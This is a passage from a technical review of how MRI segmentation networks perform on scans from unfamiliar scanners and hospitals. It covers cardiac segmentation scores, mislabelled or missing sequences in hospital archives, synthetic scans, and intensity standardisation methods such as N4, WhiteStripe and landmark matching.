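The table compares the average Dice scores of the two networks. Both trained on the same volunteers.

| Test scans | Network | Left ventricle | Heart muscle | Right ventricle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, 600 new people | Both | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | Earlier | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| ACDC | Newer | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| BSCMR-AS | Earlier | 0.82 | 0.74 | – |
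| BSCMR-AS | Newer | 0.89 | 0.83 | – |

A test on UK Biobank alone would have rated the two networks as equally good.

Chen and colleagues resampled every training and test image to 1.25 mm pixels. A heart 90 mm wide spans 50 pixels at 1.8 mm per pixel but 115 at 0.78 mm, so without resampling, a heart in a test image could span more than twice as many pixels as one of the same size in the training images. The team also randomly flipped, rotated, enlarged and shrank the training images.

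To measure what each step added, they retrained the network with one step missing, for a fifth of the usual time. With all the steps, the right ventricle in ACDC scored 0.75. The score fell to 0.58 without resampling, 0.60 without random changes of size, 0.68 without flips and 0.72 without rotations. In BSCMR-AS, flips and rotations made almost no difference. On UK Biobank's own test scans, removing a step never lowered the score by much more than 0.01.

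The largest gains came from correcting the heart's size in pixels, not its brightness. Every version rescaled brightness by mean and standard deviation, so the experiment does not show how much that step helped. Random contrast changes brought only minor improvements, and the team left them out. All three collections used the balanced gradient echo sequence, even at 3T, so contrast might matter more at hospitals that switch to the spoiled sequence at that field strength.

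The new training did not help without a larger network. With the new training, the earlier, smaller network scored 0.80, 0.67 and 0.68 on ACDC, no better than before.

Some of the remaining loss may come from differences in how experts outlined the hearts, rather than from the network. Chen and colleagues explain in their 2019 preprint that a different group of observers outlined each dataset, following its own rules, and that the groups treated the right ventricle and heart muscle differently in slices near the base. This could partly explain why the network's right-ventricular volumes agreed less well with the experts' in ACDC than in UK Biobank. The correlation at end-diastole was 0.79 in ACDC and 0.96 in UK Biobank, while for the left ventricle it was 0.97 in both.

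### Six failures left out of the scanner comparison

Chen and colleagues also compared the newer network's scores by scanner type.

| Collection and scanner | People | Left ventricle | Heart muscle | Right ventricle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSCMR-AS, Siemens | 457 | 0.88 | 0.83 | – |
| BSCMR-AS, Philips | 142 | 0.89 | 0.85 | – |
| BSCMR-AS, 1.5T | 517 | 0.88 | 0.83 | – |
| BSCMR-AS, 3T | 82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | – |
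| ACDC, 1.5T | 65 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| ACDC, 3T | 29 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The researchers concluded that the network performed similarly across scanners. The BSCMR-AS rows support this for the left ventricle and its muscle, because they include all 599 patients. Those rows provide no evidence about GE scanners or the right ventricle.

The ACDC rows are weaker evidence because the team left out six people with Dice scores below 0.50, reasoning that a few extreme values could distort the average of the small 3T group. The group sizes show that two of the six came from the 67 people scanned at 1.5T (3%) and four from the 33 scanned at 3T (12%). If the network fails more often on one scanner, leaving out the failures removes part of the difference that the comparison should measure.

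As an illustration, if the six had an average right-ventricle score of 0.25, including them would lower the average from 0.80 to 0.78 at 1.5T and to 0.73 at 3T, so the two field strengths would differ by 0.05 instead of being tied. The paper reports a right-ventricle score of 0.82 for all 100 people, which is higher than the 0.80 for the 94 left after the worst cases were removed, so the two figures cannot come from exactly the same calculation.

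The failures don't prove that 3T is harder either. With only six of them, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time. The paper doesn't report which diseases the six people had, and disease affected the scores. The left ventricle scored 0.94 in people with dilated hearts but 0.84 in those with thickened muscle, where the cavity is smaller and the same edge error lowers the score more. The heart muscle scored lowest, at 0.74, in people with an abnormal right ventricle.

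### Scanner against disease

In *The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation*, Ugurlu, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2021) varied scanner and disease separately. They used clinical scans from one London hospital trust, where an experienced cardiologist had outlined both ventricles. Differences in labelling rules between hospitals therefore can't explain their results.

The main comparison covered three scanners: a 1.5T Siemens Aera, a 1.5T Philips Ingenia and a 3T Philips Achieva. The team sorted patients into healthy people, people with dilated or similar cardiomyopathies, and people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. They trained a separate nnU-Net on 30 people from each of the five combinations of scanner and group that had enough people. The table gives the average Dice score by whether the test patients shared the training set's scanner or disease group.

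| Ventricle and moment | Same scanner | Other scanner | Same disease group | Other disease group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, end-diastole | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.940 |
| Left, end-systole | 0.887 | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.877 |
| Right, end-diastole | 0.888 | 0.790 | 0.837 | 0.815 |
| Right, end-systole | 0.838 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.751 |

Changing the scanner lowered segmentation scores by about 0.01 in the left ventricle and 0.10 to 0.11 in the right. Changing the disease group lowered them by at most 0.03, and none of those differences was statistically significant. At end-diastole, the standard deviation of the right ventricle scores rose from 0.06 on the same scanner to 0.21 on other scanners, which suggests that segmentation failed badly on some scans and was barely affected on others.

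For the left ventricle, this agrees with Chen and colleagues, who also found scanner differences of about 0.01 to 0.02. The two studies seem to disagree only about the right ventricle, for which Chen and colleagues had only the 94 ACDC scans. Their network was also trained on more than 100 times as many people as the other study's.

The average for other scanners doesn't show how much the five networks differed. The next table averages the published scores over both ventricles and both moments, weighting every test group equally.

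| Training scans | Same scanner | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens 1.5T, healthy | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Siemens 1.5T, cardiomyopathy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Philips 1.5T, healthy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Philips 3T, healthy | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Philips 3T, cardiomyopathy | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The network in the last row accounts for more than half of the scanner effect. Without it, the average loss falls from 0.056 to 0.022. The scanner alone can't be the reason, because the network trained on healthy people from the same machine lost much less. Either something about the 30 patients in the training set, or chance in such a small sample, made the network depend more on the appearance of that scanner's images. The loss was also much larger in one direction. This network scored 0.68 on healthy people from the Siemens scanner, while the network trained on healthy people from the Siemens scanner scored 0.87 on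 patients from the other scanner.

The study also tested a fairly mild change of disease. The team dropped diagnoses with few patients or very varied anatomy, and the remaining groups include neither congenital heart disease nor abnormal right ventricles. Chen and colleagues' network segmented the heart muscle least accurately in patients with abnormal right ventricles. The finding that scanners matter more than disease therefore applies only to the conditions the study compared.

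Training on a mix of scanners worked well even without extra data. A network trained on ten healthy people from each of the three scanners averaged 0.90 across all nine test groups, about the same as the single-scanner networks scored on images from their own scanners. Training on a mix of disease groups from the Philips 3T scanner helped less, and that network scored only 0.75 on healthy people from the Siemens scanner.

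### Large losses in the left ventricle

A network's Dice score for the left ventricle can also fall by far more than 0.01. In *MRI Manufacturer Shift and Adaptation*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used 150 cine examinations, 50 from each of three manufacturers, and trained one network per manufacturer. The three networks' average Dice scores fell from 0.90 to 0.69, from 0.91 to 0.60 and from 0.89 to 0.64 on other manufacturers' scans.

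An earlier paper from the group, *The Domain Shift Problem of Medical Image Segmentation and Vendor-Adaptation by Unet-GAN* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2019), names the scanner manufacturers. The group trained a segmentation network on 35 people scanned on Philips machines, then tried two ways to handle differences between manufacturers. The first added random noise to the training images. The second used another network to make Siemens and GE images look like Philips ones before segmentation. That network was trained on unlabelled scans of different people, with a penalty for changing the structures in the image.

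| Test scans | Original network | Trained with noise | Redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips | 0.89 | 0.88 | – |
| GE | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Siemens | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Redrawing changes the images but not the patients or the experts' outlines. It recovered about 80% of the performance loss on Siemens scans and 85% on GE scans, so most of the loss must have come from the images' appearance. People could easily find the left ventricle in the original images, and in the GE examples the redrawn version looked almost the same to the eye.

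The UK Biobank network's score for the left ventricle fell by only about 0.05 on clinical scans. It was trained on more than 100 times as many people as the 2019 Philips network, and its training included random changes to image size and orientation, a step not described in the 2019 paper. These differences probably explain much of why its score fell less, but no experiment has separated their effects. The Philips scans in BSCMR-AS may also be more similar to UK Biobank's scans than the Siemens scans in Yan and colleagues' collection were to their Philips scans.

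### From an edge error to ejection fraction

Doctors rarely use the outline itself. They use it to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that a ventricle pumps out with each beat:

ejection fraction = (end-diastolic volume − end-systolic volume) / end-diastolic volume

A left ventricle that holds 150 mL when full and 60 mL when contracted has an ejection fraction of 60%. If the cavity is treated as a sphere, its radius shrinks from 33.0 to 24.3 mm. The table shows the effect of the model placing the edge 1 mm off, which is slightly more than half the width of a UK Biobank pixel.

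| Error in the outline | Full volume | Contracted volume | Ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 mL | 60 mL | 60% |
| 1 mm too far in, both times | 137 mL | 53 mL | 61% |
| 1 mm too far in, end-systole only | 150 mL | 53 mL | 65% |
| 1 mm in at end-diastole, 1 mm out at end-systole | 137 mL | 68 mL | 50% |

Errors in the same direction at end-diastole and end-systole largely cancel in the ejection fraction, although both volumes are about 10% too small. Errors in opposite directions add up, and here they bring a healthy heart close to the limit below which doctors often call pumping reduced. The Dice scores in the second and fourth rows are the same, about 0.95 at end-diastole and 0.94 at end-systole. The ejection fraction can therefore be off by 1 percentage point or by 10 when the Dice score is as good as the UK Biobank network's on its own test set.

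Slice planning can cause a similar error. If the cavity covers 10 cm² of an 8 mm top slice at end-systole, that slice contains 8 mL of blood. A model that misses the cavity there at end-systole, but not at end-diastole, would give an ejection fraction of 65% instead of 60%. Chen and colleagues' network failed more often in slices near the base and tip of the heart. In one of their examples, it missed the left ventricle near the base at end-systole.

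In the 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, the network's ejection fractions had a correlation of only 0.005 with the reference values for one unfamiliar manufacturer, which made them useless for ranking patients. The correlation for another was 0.77, although the Dice scores for the two were close (0.69 and 0.72). Redrawing the images raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.94, respectively.

### UK Biobank as a starting point

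More recent work trains a model on UK Biobank first and then on clinical scans. In *A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CineMA on 74,916 UK Biobank examinations without any outlines. The model learned to fill in hidden parts of each image. The team then fine-tuned it on expert outlines from ACDC and two related collections, M&Ms and M&Ms2. M&Ms comes from a challenge with scans from several centres and manufacturers.

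On held-out patients from those three collections, the model's average error in ejection fraction was 3.3 percentage points for the left ventricle and 5.5 for the right. The team then applied the model, without further training, to a public collection called Kaggle, where its left-ventricular error was 4.8 points, compared with 6.9 for an earlier foundation model. The Kaggle patients also had much higher ejection fractions than those in the training collections, so the rise from 3.3 to 4.8 reflects the change in patients as well as any change in scanners.

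Another collection, Rescan, contains two scans of each person, nearly always taken within a week of each other. The table shows how much the measured ejection fraction varied between the two scans.

| Model | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|
| CineMA, prepared on UK Biobank | 8.5% |
| Same design, not prepared | 10.2% |
| U-Net, not prepared | 12.0% |

The first two rows differ only in the preparation, so the uniform UK Biobank images helped on unfamiliar scans. However, at an ejection fraction of 60%, a coefficient of variation of 8.5% is still a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between scans of a heart that has probably not changed.

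Pretraining also reduced the number of labelled scans needed. With a fifth of the labelled scans, CineMA had an error of 5.6 points on Kaggle and a variation of 9.2% on Rescan, both lower than for a U-Net trained on all the labelled scans. But Fu and colleagues fine-tuned every version on clinical scans before testing it, so these results don't show how a model trained only on UK Biobank would perform.

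## Missing, substituted and mislabelled sequences in hospital archives

In most tests so far, researchers made sure each model received the types of scan it was built for. In routine use, software has to find those scans in an archive. For a brain tumour model that needs the four BraTS sequences, the software may find only three, or a thick-slice scan in place of a three-dimensional one, or a scan taken before the gadolinium injection but labelled as taken after it.

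### How an archive identifies a sequence

Every DICOM file has a header, and several of its fields help to identify the sequence:

- **Series Description** and **Protocol Name** are free text, which staff can edit.
- **Sequence Name** holds the manufacturer's own name for the sequence.
- **Scanning Sequence** gives the broad family, such as spin echo or gradient echo.
- **Contrast/Bolus Agent** records whether the patient received a contrast agent.
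- Numerical fields give the slice thickness, TE and TR (which manufacturers define differently).

*Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* (Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptive fields are often incomplete, depend on the local language or disappear when a hospital anonymises the files. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* reports that the Sequence Name field was missing from nearly half of the sequences from two research programmes. According to *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, such gaps rarely bother a doctor viewing the images but cause problems when researchers combine datasets.

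In *MR-Class*, Salome, Sforazzini and colleagues (2023) found 2,704 different free-text series descriptions among 34,956 images of patients with brain tumours. Some gave only "SE" (spin echo) or "axial", which could refer to almost any type of scan.

### How often labels are wrong and scans are missing

Salome and colleagues had experts label every image by eye and compared these labels with the headers. The table shows the percentage of images whose series description was misleading or too vague to identify them. The first two groups come from Heidelberg University Hospital and the third from a public collection.

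| Sequence | Heidelberg, 320 patients | Heidelberg, 197 patients | Public, 256 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted, no contrast agent | 15.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% |
| T1-weighted, with contrast agent | 13.9% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| T2-weighted | 9.3% | 11.7% | 10.3% |
| FLAIR | 7.2% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| All images, including other types | 11.4% of 20,101 | 10.6% of 11,333 | 10.7% of 3,522 |

A model that needs all four sequences is more exposed to labelling errors than these figures suggest. At the rates in the first column, 38% of examinations would have at least one bad label if errors were independent. The real share is probably lower, because errors are likely to cluster on particular scanners.

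Missing scans are common too. *Robust Deep Learning–based Segmentation of Glioblastoma on Routine Clinical MRI Scans* (Eijgelaar, Visser and colleagues, 2020) used scans taken before surgery from 634 patients at six hospitals. The study included only patients with a post-contrast T1-weighted scan, but 345 (54%) lacked at least one of the other three sequences. The missing scans were concentrated in certain hospitals, including one that often had no T2-weighted scan and another that often had neither T2-weighted nor FLAIR. The patients had surgery in 2012 and 2013, so the percentage may be different today.

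*Optimizing MRI sequence classification performance* (Mahmutoglu, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of scans from 667 children with brain tumours. The collection contains 502 usable FLAIR scans, so at least 165 of the children (25%) have no usable FLAIR scan. Some of the missing scans may exist at the hospitals but never have reached the researchers.

Substituted scans are harder to count. In Kujawa and colleagues' archive of children with neuroblastic tumours, 7,272 of 9,489 T1-weighted series (77%) were taken after a contrast injection. Software that picked any series labelled "T1" would usually get a post-contrast scan, even if the model needed a pre-contrast one. The contrast field is often empty, and the other settings can be identical before and after the injection.

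*A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* reports that human reviewers of a Scottish archive of CT and MRI scans could not identify the sequence type in 85 of 707 series (12.0%) and could not tell whether the patient had received a contrast agent in 104 (14.7%).

None of these studies counted how often a two-dimensional scan replaces a three-dimensional one. But slice thickness ranged from 0.9 to 7.5 mm in the images that Salome and colleagues labelled, so a scan correctly labelled "T1-weighted" may not be detailed enough for brain volumetry.

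### One wrong label, step by step

Salome and colleagues also tested what wrong labels do to a prediction. They used post-contrast T1-weighted scans from the second Heidelberg group to predict how soon a tumour would grow again after the start of radiotherapy. When they chose scans by series description, they included seven pre-contrast T1-weighted scans and three T2-weighted scans by mistake. One of those seven would pass through the pipeline like this:

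1. The description appears to match, so the software accepts the file.
2. The software adds the tumour outline from the radiotherapy plan. The outline fits, because the anatomy is the same.
3. It measures brightness and texture inside the outline. Tissue that gadolinium would have brightened is dark, so the numbers describe a tumour that does not enhance.
4. The survival model converts the numbers into a risk, which looks no different from any other patient's.

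In a segmentation program, the same mistake could give an enhancing tumour volume of 0 mL, which a doctor might take for a response to treatment.

The team scored the survival models with the concordance index, the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will relapse first. The index was 0.57 with scans chosen by description and 0.66 with scans chosen by the team's image classifier. The size of this gain is uncertain because the two models used different tumour measurements (four in one, two in the other) and the team evaluated both by resampling the same patients.

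### Sequence classifiers at new hospitals

A sequence classifier works from the image itself, so a wrong or empty header doesn't affect its output. But like any other model, it can fail on scans unlike those it was trained on.

Mahmutoglu and colleagues trained two networks, ResNet-18 and MedViT, on scans from a collection of 63,327 sequences from adults with glioblastoma at 249 hospitals. ResNet-18 is an ordinary convolutional network, and MedViT adds transformer layers. The researchers tested both networks on 2,383 sequences from the children's collection, which covered 51 centres and scanners from 0.2T to 3T. The benchmark was an earlier ResNet-18 from *Deep Learning-based Type Identification of Volumetric MRI Sequences* (2021).

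| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.73 | – |
| ResNet-18 | 0.790 | 0.809 |
| MedViT | 0.893 | 0.905 |

The adjustment uses knowledge of what the new archive contains. The networks had been trained to recognise nine types of image, three of which (ADC maps and two kinds of diffusion-weighted scan) were absent from the children's data. The team blocked those three labels, so the network gave the next most likely label instead. For MedViT, this corrected about 29 of 255 errors, but it barely improved results for post-contrast T1-weighted scans. The adjusted network would also mislabel any ADC map that did appear in the archive.

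The benchmark scored 73% here, down from up to 96.8% in its developers' own tests. The cause is unclear because the patients, hospitals, field strengths and mix of sequences all changed together. Image types outside the four main sequences made up about 55% of the adult training data but only 9% of the children's scans.

Salome and colleagues' classifier, MR-Class, did better on adults with tumours similar to those in its training data. It was 96.7% accurate on the second Heidelberg group and 94.4% on the public collection. MR-Class uses a separate network for each main type of image and labels an image "other" if no network's confidence reaches 95%. Blur and other artefacts caused 273 of its 620 errors. Another 122 involved tumours that had displaced the ventricles, so discarding every scan that MR-Class can't identify would tend to remove patients with large tumours.

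The team suggests comparing the classifier's answer with the series description and having a person check any disagreement. If the two made errors independently, a person would have to check about 13% of the images in the second Heidelberg group, or roughly 1,500, and both would be wrong on only about 40.

Automated labelling still has the most trouble identifying whether a contrast agent was used. Kujawa and colleagues built a chain of classifiers, most of which read header fields. The step that separates T1-weighted, T2-weighted and diffusion-weighted scans was 99.4% accurate. The contrast step, which analyses one slice of each T1-weighted series, was 84.1% accurate, but always answering "post-contrast" would have scored 77%. The published results imply that the full chain labelled 149 of 444 pre-contrast series (34%) as post-contrast.

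The full chain was 85.3% accurate, with almost no difference between 1.5T and 3T or between GE, Philips and Siemens, but all three manufacturers were in the training data. For manufacturers not in the training data, Kujawa and colleagues cite a body-scan classifier by Kim and others that was 99.4% accurate overall but had an F1 score of only 0.865 when tested across manufacturers.

General-purpose models may eventually reduce the need to train models specifically for sequence labelling. In *Evaluating Vision Language Foundation Models*, Tripathi (2025) tested a medical model without that training. It was 92.1% accurate on 140 sequences but 82% accurate on a larger set of 571, where it sometimes confused diffusion-weighted images with ADC maps.

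### Refusing the case or training with gaps

When a sequence really is missing, the simplest response is to refuse the case, but in the six-hospital collection that would exclude more than half of the patients. Eijgelaar and colleagues tested filling the gap with a blank image. Their network, trained on BraTS, outlined the tumour core with a median Dice score of 0.81 on BraTS patients and 0.65 on hospital patients with all four sequences. The score was only 0.095 on hospital patients with at least one sequence missing, so refusing those cases would have been the right choice for this network.

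The number of missing sequences did not predict how much performance fell. Researchers blanked out sequences in the scans of 20 patients who had all four. The median score was 0.13 when only FLAIR was missing, but 0.41 when both FLAIR and the pre-contrast T1-weighted scan were missing. A rule that accepts any case with three of the four sequences would therefore let through some of the worst results.

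Developers can prepare a network for missing sequences by blanking out sequences at random during training. Eijgelaar and colleagues blanked each of the three secondary sequences with a probability of 20%. Dice scores rose for every combination of missing scans. With all four scans present, the median rose from 0.53 to 0.77, although this gain was not statistically significant. Training on hospital patients whose scans were actually missing sequences worked at least as well. In one patient with neither T2-weighted nor FLAIR scans, the Dice score was 0.001 for the original network, 0.41 after random blanking, and 0.82 for a network trained with both random blanking and scans from five of the hospitals.

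Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*, tried the same idea with nnU-Net. They trained it on BraTS patients from other hospitals and tested it on 403 patients from the University of Pennsylvania, whose scans had been prepared in the same way. They blanked out the FLAIR scan to simulate a missing one. The table gives the median Dice score for the whole tumour and the average error in its volume.

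| Training | Dice, FLAIR present | Dice, FLAIR missing | Volume error, FLAIR missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sequences | 0.955 | 0.604 | −45.6 mL |
| FLAIR blank in 35% of training samples | 0.956 | 0.926 | +0.8 mL |
| Three sequences only | – | 0.935 | +0.8 mL |

Random blanking during training did not reduce performance when FLAIR was available. When FLAIR was missing, a network trained without it did just as well as the blanking-trained network, so the advantage of blanking is that one model can handle both situations. The average volume error also doesn't show how far off individual measurements can be. With FLAIR missing, 95% of the blanking-trained network's errors should fall between about −21 and +22 mL.

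Leaving out FLAIR mainly made the outline of the oedema less accurate. The tumour core still scored 0.944 without it, even with ordinary training, whereas Eijgelaar and colleagues' network largely failed on the core. The effect of a missing scan therefore depends on the network and its training data as well as on the sequence.

### Synthetic T1-weighted images and brain atrophy

The remaining option is to generate the missing scan from an existing one. Brain volumetry programs usually need a three-dimensional T1-weighted scan with 1 mm voxels, which hospitals often don't acquire. In *Deep learning-based synthetic brain MRI for the assessment of regional atrophy patterns*, Riedel, Schramm and colleagues (2026) tested SynthSR, a neural network supplied with FreeSurfer that creates such a scan from other sequences.

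The study included ten people with Alzheimer's disease, ten with frontotemporal dementia (which mainly shrinks the frontal and temporal lobes) and ten healthy controls. All had a real T1-weighted scan on the same 3T Siemens scanner. SynthSR produced synthetic T1-weighted scans from a FLAIR scan with 1 mm voxels, a 4 mm version of that scan and a T2-weighted scan with 4 mm slices.

FreeSurfer's standard pipeline, recon-all, failed on some of the synthetic images, so the team used AssemblyNet and SynthSeg+ instead. Such a failure at least alerts the user. The two replacement programs produced volumes, but AssemblyNet's were roughly 10% too large overall. The next table shows how much larger each lobe's average volume was on synthetic images made from the 1 mm FLAIR scan, the best of the three inputs. The percentages follow from the published group averages. (One person with Alzheimer's disease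 had no usable FLAIR scan.)

| Lobe | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal | +13% | +18% | +8% |
| Temporal | +19% | +17% | +8% |
| Parietal | +12% | +7% | +5% |
| Occipital | +11% | +7% | +5% |

In Riedel and colleagues' averages for frontotemporal dementia, SynthSR enlarged the frontal and temporal lobes more than twice as much as the other two lobes. Both patient groups also gained more volume than the controls. These results appear to conflict with the paper's conclusion that the errors were no larger in the regions each disease affects. They would be expected if SynthSR partly replaced shrunken tissue with typical anatomy, although blurred tissue edges probably also contributed.

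The difference in hippocampal volume between people with Alzheimer's disease and controls was also smaller on the generated images, although the average volume in patients did not change significantly. On real scans, the hippocampus was 0.68 mL smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease than in controls. The difference was 0.40 mL on images made from the 1 mm FLAIR scan, and there was no difference on images made from the T2-weighted scan. These estimates are imprecise because each group had only ten people.

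The synthetic images also changed the diagnosis. For patients with frontotemporal dementia, a classifier linked to AssemblyNet gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 83% on real scans but only 23–27% on synthetic ones. With the synthetic scans, it classed many of these patients as cognitively normal. For patients with Alzheimer's disease, the probability of the correct diagnosis did not change significantly, but it was only 53% on real scans.

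Skipping the synthesis may be safer for measuring whole-brain volume. When the team ran SynthSeg+ directly on the FLAIR and T2-weighted scans, whole-brain volume differed significantly from the result for real T1-weighted scans in only one comparison. SynthSeg+ still tended to overestimate white matter and underestimate grey matter.

### What a completeness check catches

A completeness check can count the files, read their headers or run a classifier on the images. Each would catch different problems.

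| Problem | Count files | Read headers | Classify images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No FLAIR scan | Yes, unless a duplicate fills the gap | Yes, if labels are correct | Usually |
| 5 mm slices in place of 1 mm | No | Yes, if slice thickness is correct | No, if it checks only the type |
| Pre-contrast scan labelled post-contrast | No | Not if the contrast field is empty | Sometimes |
| Corrupted or badly blurred image | No | No | Sometimes, as "other" |
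| Synthetic scan in place of a real one | No | Only if the header records it | Unknown |
| Right sequence, unfamiliar contrast | No | Partly, from TR and TE | No |

Header values can mislead even when they are correct. Riedel and colleagues' 4 mm FLAIR images had pixels about 0.5 mm wide, but software had made them from a scan with 1 mm voxels, so the finer grid added no detail.

Better sequence classifiers would not solve the problem in the last row. Developers train them to recognise a T1-weighted scan from any scanner, and therefore to ignore differences in contrast that can cause another model to fail. At the clinic where AVRA's agreement with the radiologist fell to 0.34, the scans were T1-weighted, as AVRA requires, so even a perfect sequence classifier would have labelled them all as suitable.

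## Trials of intensity standardisation

A scan can use the right sequence and still have brightness values unlike those in a model's training data. Intensity standardisation remaps the values before the model processes the scan. It needs no labelled scans from the new hospital, so developers often try it first.

### The usual methods

**N4** corrects the bias field, and usually comes before any other step. Zhu, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *VHU-Net*, write the problem as:

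r = b · f + n

Here r is the recorded image, b the bias field, f the image without it and n the noise. If b is 1.5 on one side of the head, white matter with a true brightness of 160 appears there as 240. Grey matter on the other side may also be 240, and no remapping of brightness values can then separate the two. N4 works in four steps:

1. It takes the logarithm of the image, which turns multiplication by b into addition.
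2. A bias field smears each tissue's peak in the histogram (the count of voxels at each brightness). N4 sharpens the histogram to estimate the values without the field.
3. It fits a smooth surface to the difference between the recorded and the estimated values.
4. It subtracts the surface and repeats the process, allowing finer variation as it goes, until the surface hardly changes.

This works well in the brain, where each tissue has a fairly uniform brightness. According to Zhu and colleagues, tissues in the abdomen and prostate vary too much for it to work well there. A large lesion with gradual edges could also cause errors in N4's correction, because the lesion brightens one region much as a nearby coil does. Newer correction networks are often trained on N4's output, since truly uniform images are hard to obtain, so they can reproduce its errors.

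**Z-score scaling**, a common method, rescales a scan's intensities by their mean and standard deviation. For brain scans, software usually calculates both numbers inside a mask that leaves out the skull, so the result depends on the mask. In *Standardization of brain MR images across machines and protocols* (Carré and colleagues, 2020), the masks differed between 1.5T and 3T scans of the same sequence, so the team kept only the area where the masks overlapped, which a hospital with one scan per patient can't do.

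**WhiteStripe** uses healthy white matter as its reference. Reinhold, Dewey and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Impact of Intensity Normalization on MR Image Synthesis*, describe the steps. Software smooths the histogram and finds the white matter peak, which is the brightest peak on a T1-weighted scan. It then selects the voxels within five percentile points on either side of the peak (the "stripe") and calculates:

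new value = (value − white matter peak) / standard deviation of the stripe

A WhiteStripe value of −3 means three standard deviations darker than healthy white matter. *Rxnat*, which describes software for downloading public scans, shows why such a reference helps. In its example, two public collections differed clearly in unprocessed brightness, even within a single type of tissue. WhiteStripe fails if the software picks the wrong histogram peak. This is a particular risk on FLAIR scans, where grey and white matter can merge into one peak.

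**The landmark method** of Nyúl and Udupa, also called histogram matching, lines up several points of the histogram instead of one or two.

### The landmark method on a small histogram

Take some tiny FLAIR scans of 100 voxels each, with 20 voxels of fluid, 40 of white matter and 40 of grey matter. All brightness values are invented, and every voxel of a tissue has the same one. The landmarks are the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which here means the brightness of the 10th, 50th and 90th voxels, counting from the darkest. (Reinhold and colleagues used 11 landmarks, from the 1st percentile to the 99th.)

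The first stage learns standard landmarks from the training scans, here just two.

| Training scan | 10th (fluid) | 50th (white matter) | 90th (grey matter) | 50th after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 260 | 350 | 70 |

Rescaling moves each scan's lowest landmark to 0 and its highest to 100. For scan A, the middle landmark becomes 100 × (100 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 80. The average of 80 and 70 is 75, so the standard landmarks are 0, 75 and 100.

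The second stage maps a new scan onto this scale. Suppose its fluid has a brightness of 40, its white matter 160 and its grey matter 240. Two straight lines join the landmarks:

- For x from 40 to 160, the new value is 75 × (x − 40) / 120.
- For x from 160 to 240, the new value is 75 + 25 × (x − 160) / 80.

White matter becomes 75 and grey matter 100, as intended. A voxel that is half fluid and half white matter has a brightness of 100 and becomes 37.5.

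### How a lesion or the neck moves normal tissue

Suppose the new patient has a large lesion with a brightness of 400, which replaces 12 white matter voxels. The 50th voxel is now grey matter and the 90th is lesion, so the landmarks are 40, 240 and 400. Standardisation then maps grey matter to 75, the standard value for white matter, and the lesion to 100, the standard value for grey matter.

A different field of view can cause a similar problem. If the original scan also includes 80 voxels of neck tissue with a brightness of 100, the middle landmark falls at the brightness of the neck tissue. The table gives the new values of healthy tissue in each case.

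| New scan | Landmark method, white / grey | Z-score, white / grey |
|---|---|---|
| Brain only | 75 / 100 | −0.11 / 0.98 |
| With large lesion | 45 / 75 | −0.35 / 0.41 |
| With neck in view | 86 / 100 | 0.35 / 1.59 |

Z-score scaling also gives healthy tissue the wrong intensities, but because it is linear, it preserves the lesion's relative contrast. The gap between lesion and grey matter is twice the gap between grey and white matter both before and after scaling. The landmark method shrinks the lesion–grey gap to 25, less than the grey–white gap of 30. WhiteStripe would give healthy tissue the same values in all three scans, provided it found the white matter peak each time.

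The reverse mistake makes healthy tissue look like a lesion. If every training scan had contained a lesion like this one, the standard landmarks would be 0, 56 and 100, with the lesion at 100. Grey matter in a healthy brain would then also be mapped to 100, the same value as the lesion.

A lesion would have to be very large to move the median this far, filling 12% of a 1,400 mL brain mask, or 168 mL. The outer landmarks are much more sensitive to lesions. Only 1% of the mask, or 14 mL, lies above the 99th percentile, so a landmark there can fall on a lesion in one patient and on healthy tissue in another. *Harmonization Strategies in Multicenter MRI-Based Radiomics* lists seven principles for standardisation, including that it should preserve the order of brightness values and should not be affected by disease. The landmark method meets the first of these two principles but not always the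 second.

Removing the skull and neck beforehand would prevent the field-of-view error, but Ou, Zöllei and colleagues report in *Field of View Normalization in Multi-Site Brain MRI* that skull removal with fixed settings often fails or is inaccurate when scans come from several sites.

For the prostate, *Federated Learning with Research Prototypes for Multi-Center MRI-based Detection of Prostate Cancer* (2022) scales each image using the 1st and 99th percentiles inside the gland, then applies z-score scaling. This keeps rectal gas or extra fat at the edge of the image from affecting the first step. But the method needs an outline of the gland, either from a radiologist or from another network that might fail on a new scanner. If both steps use the same voxels, the second makes the first redundant, because both are linear.

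### White matter lesions at new hospitals

Ghazvanchahi, Maralani and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of U-Net on five versions of the same FLAIR scans (*Effect of Intensity Standardization on Deep Learning for WML Segmentation*). The 60 training scans came from a public challenge and were split equally among GE, Philips and Siemens scanners. The 128 test scans came from three other studies of dementia and vascular disease. All the scans were at 3T, so the trial did not test changes in field strength.

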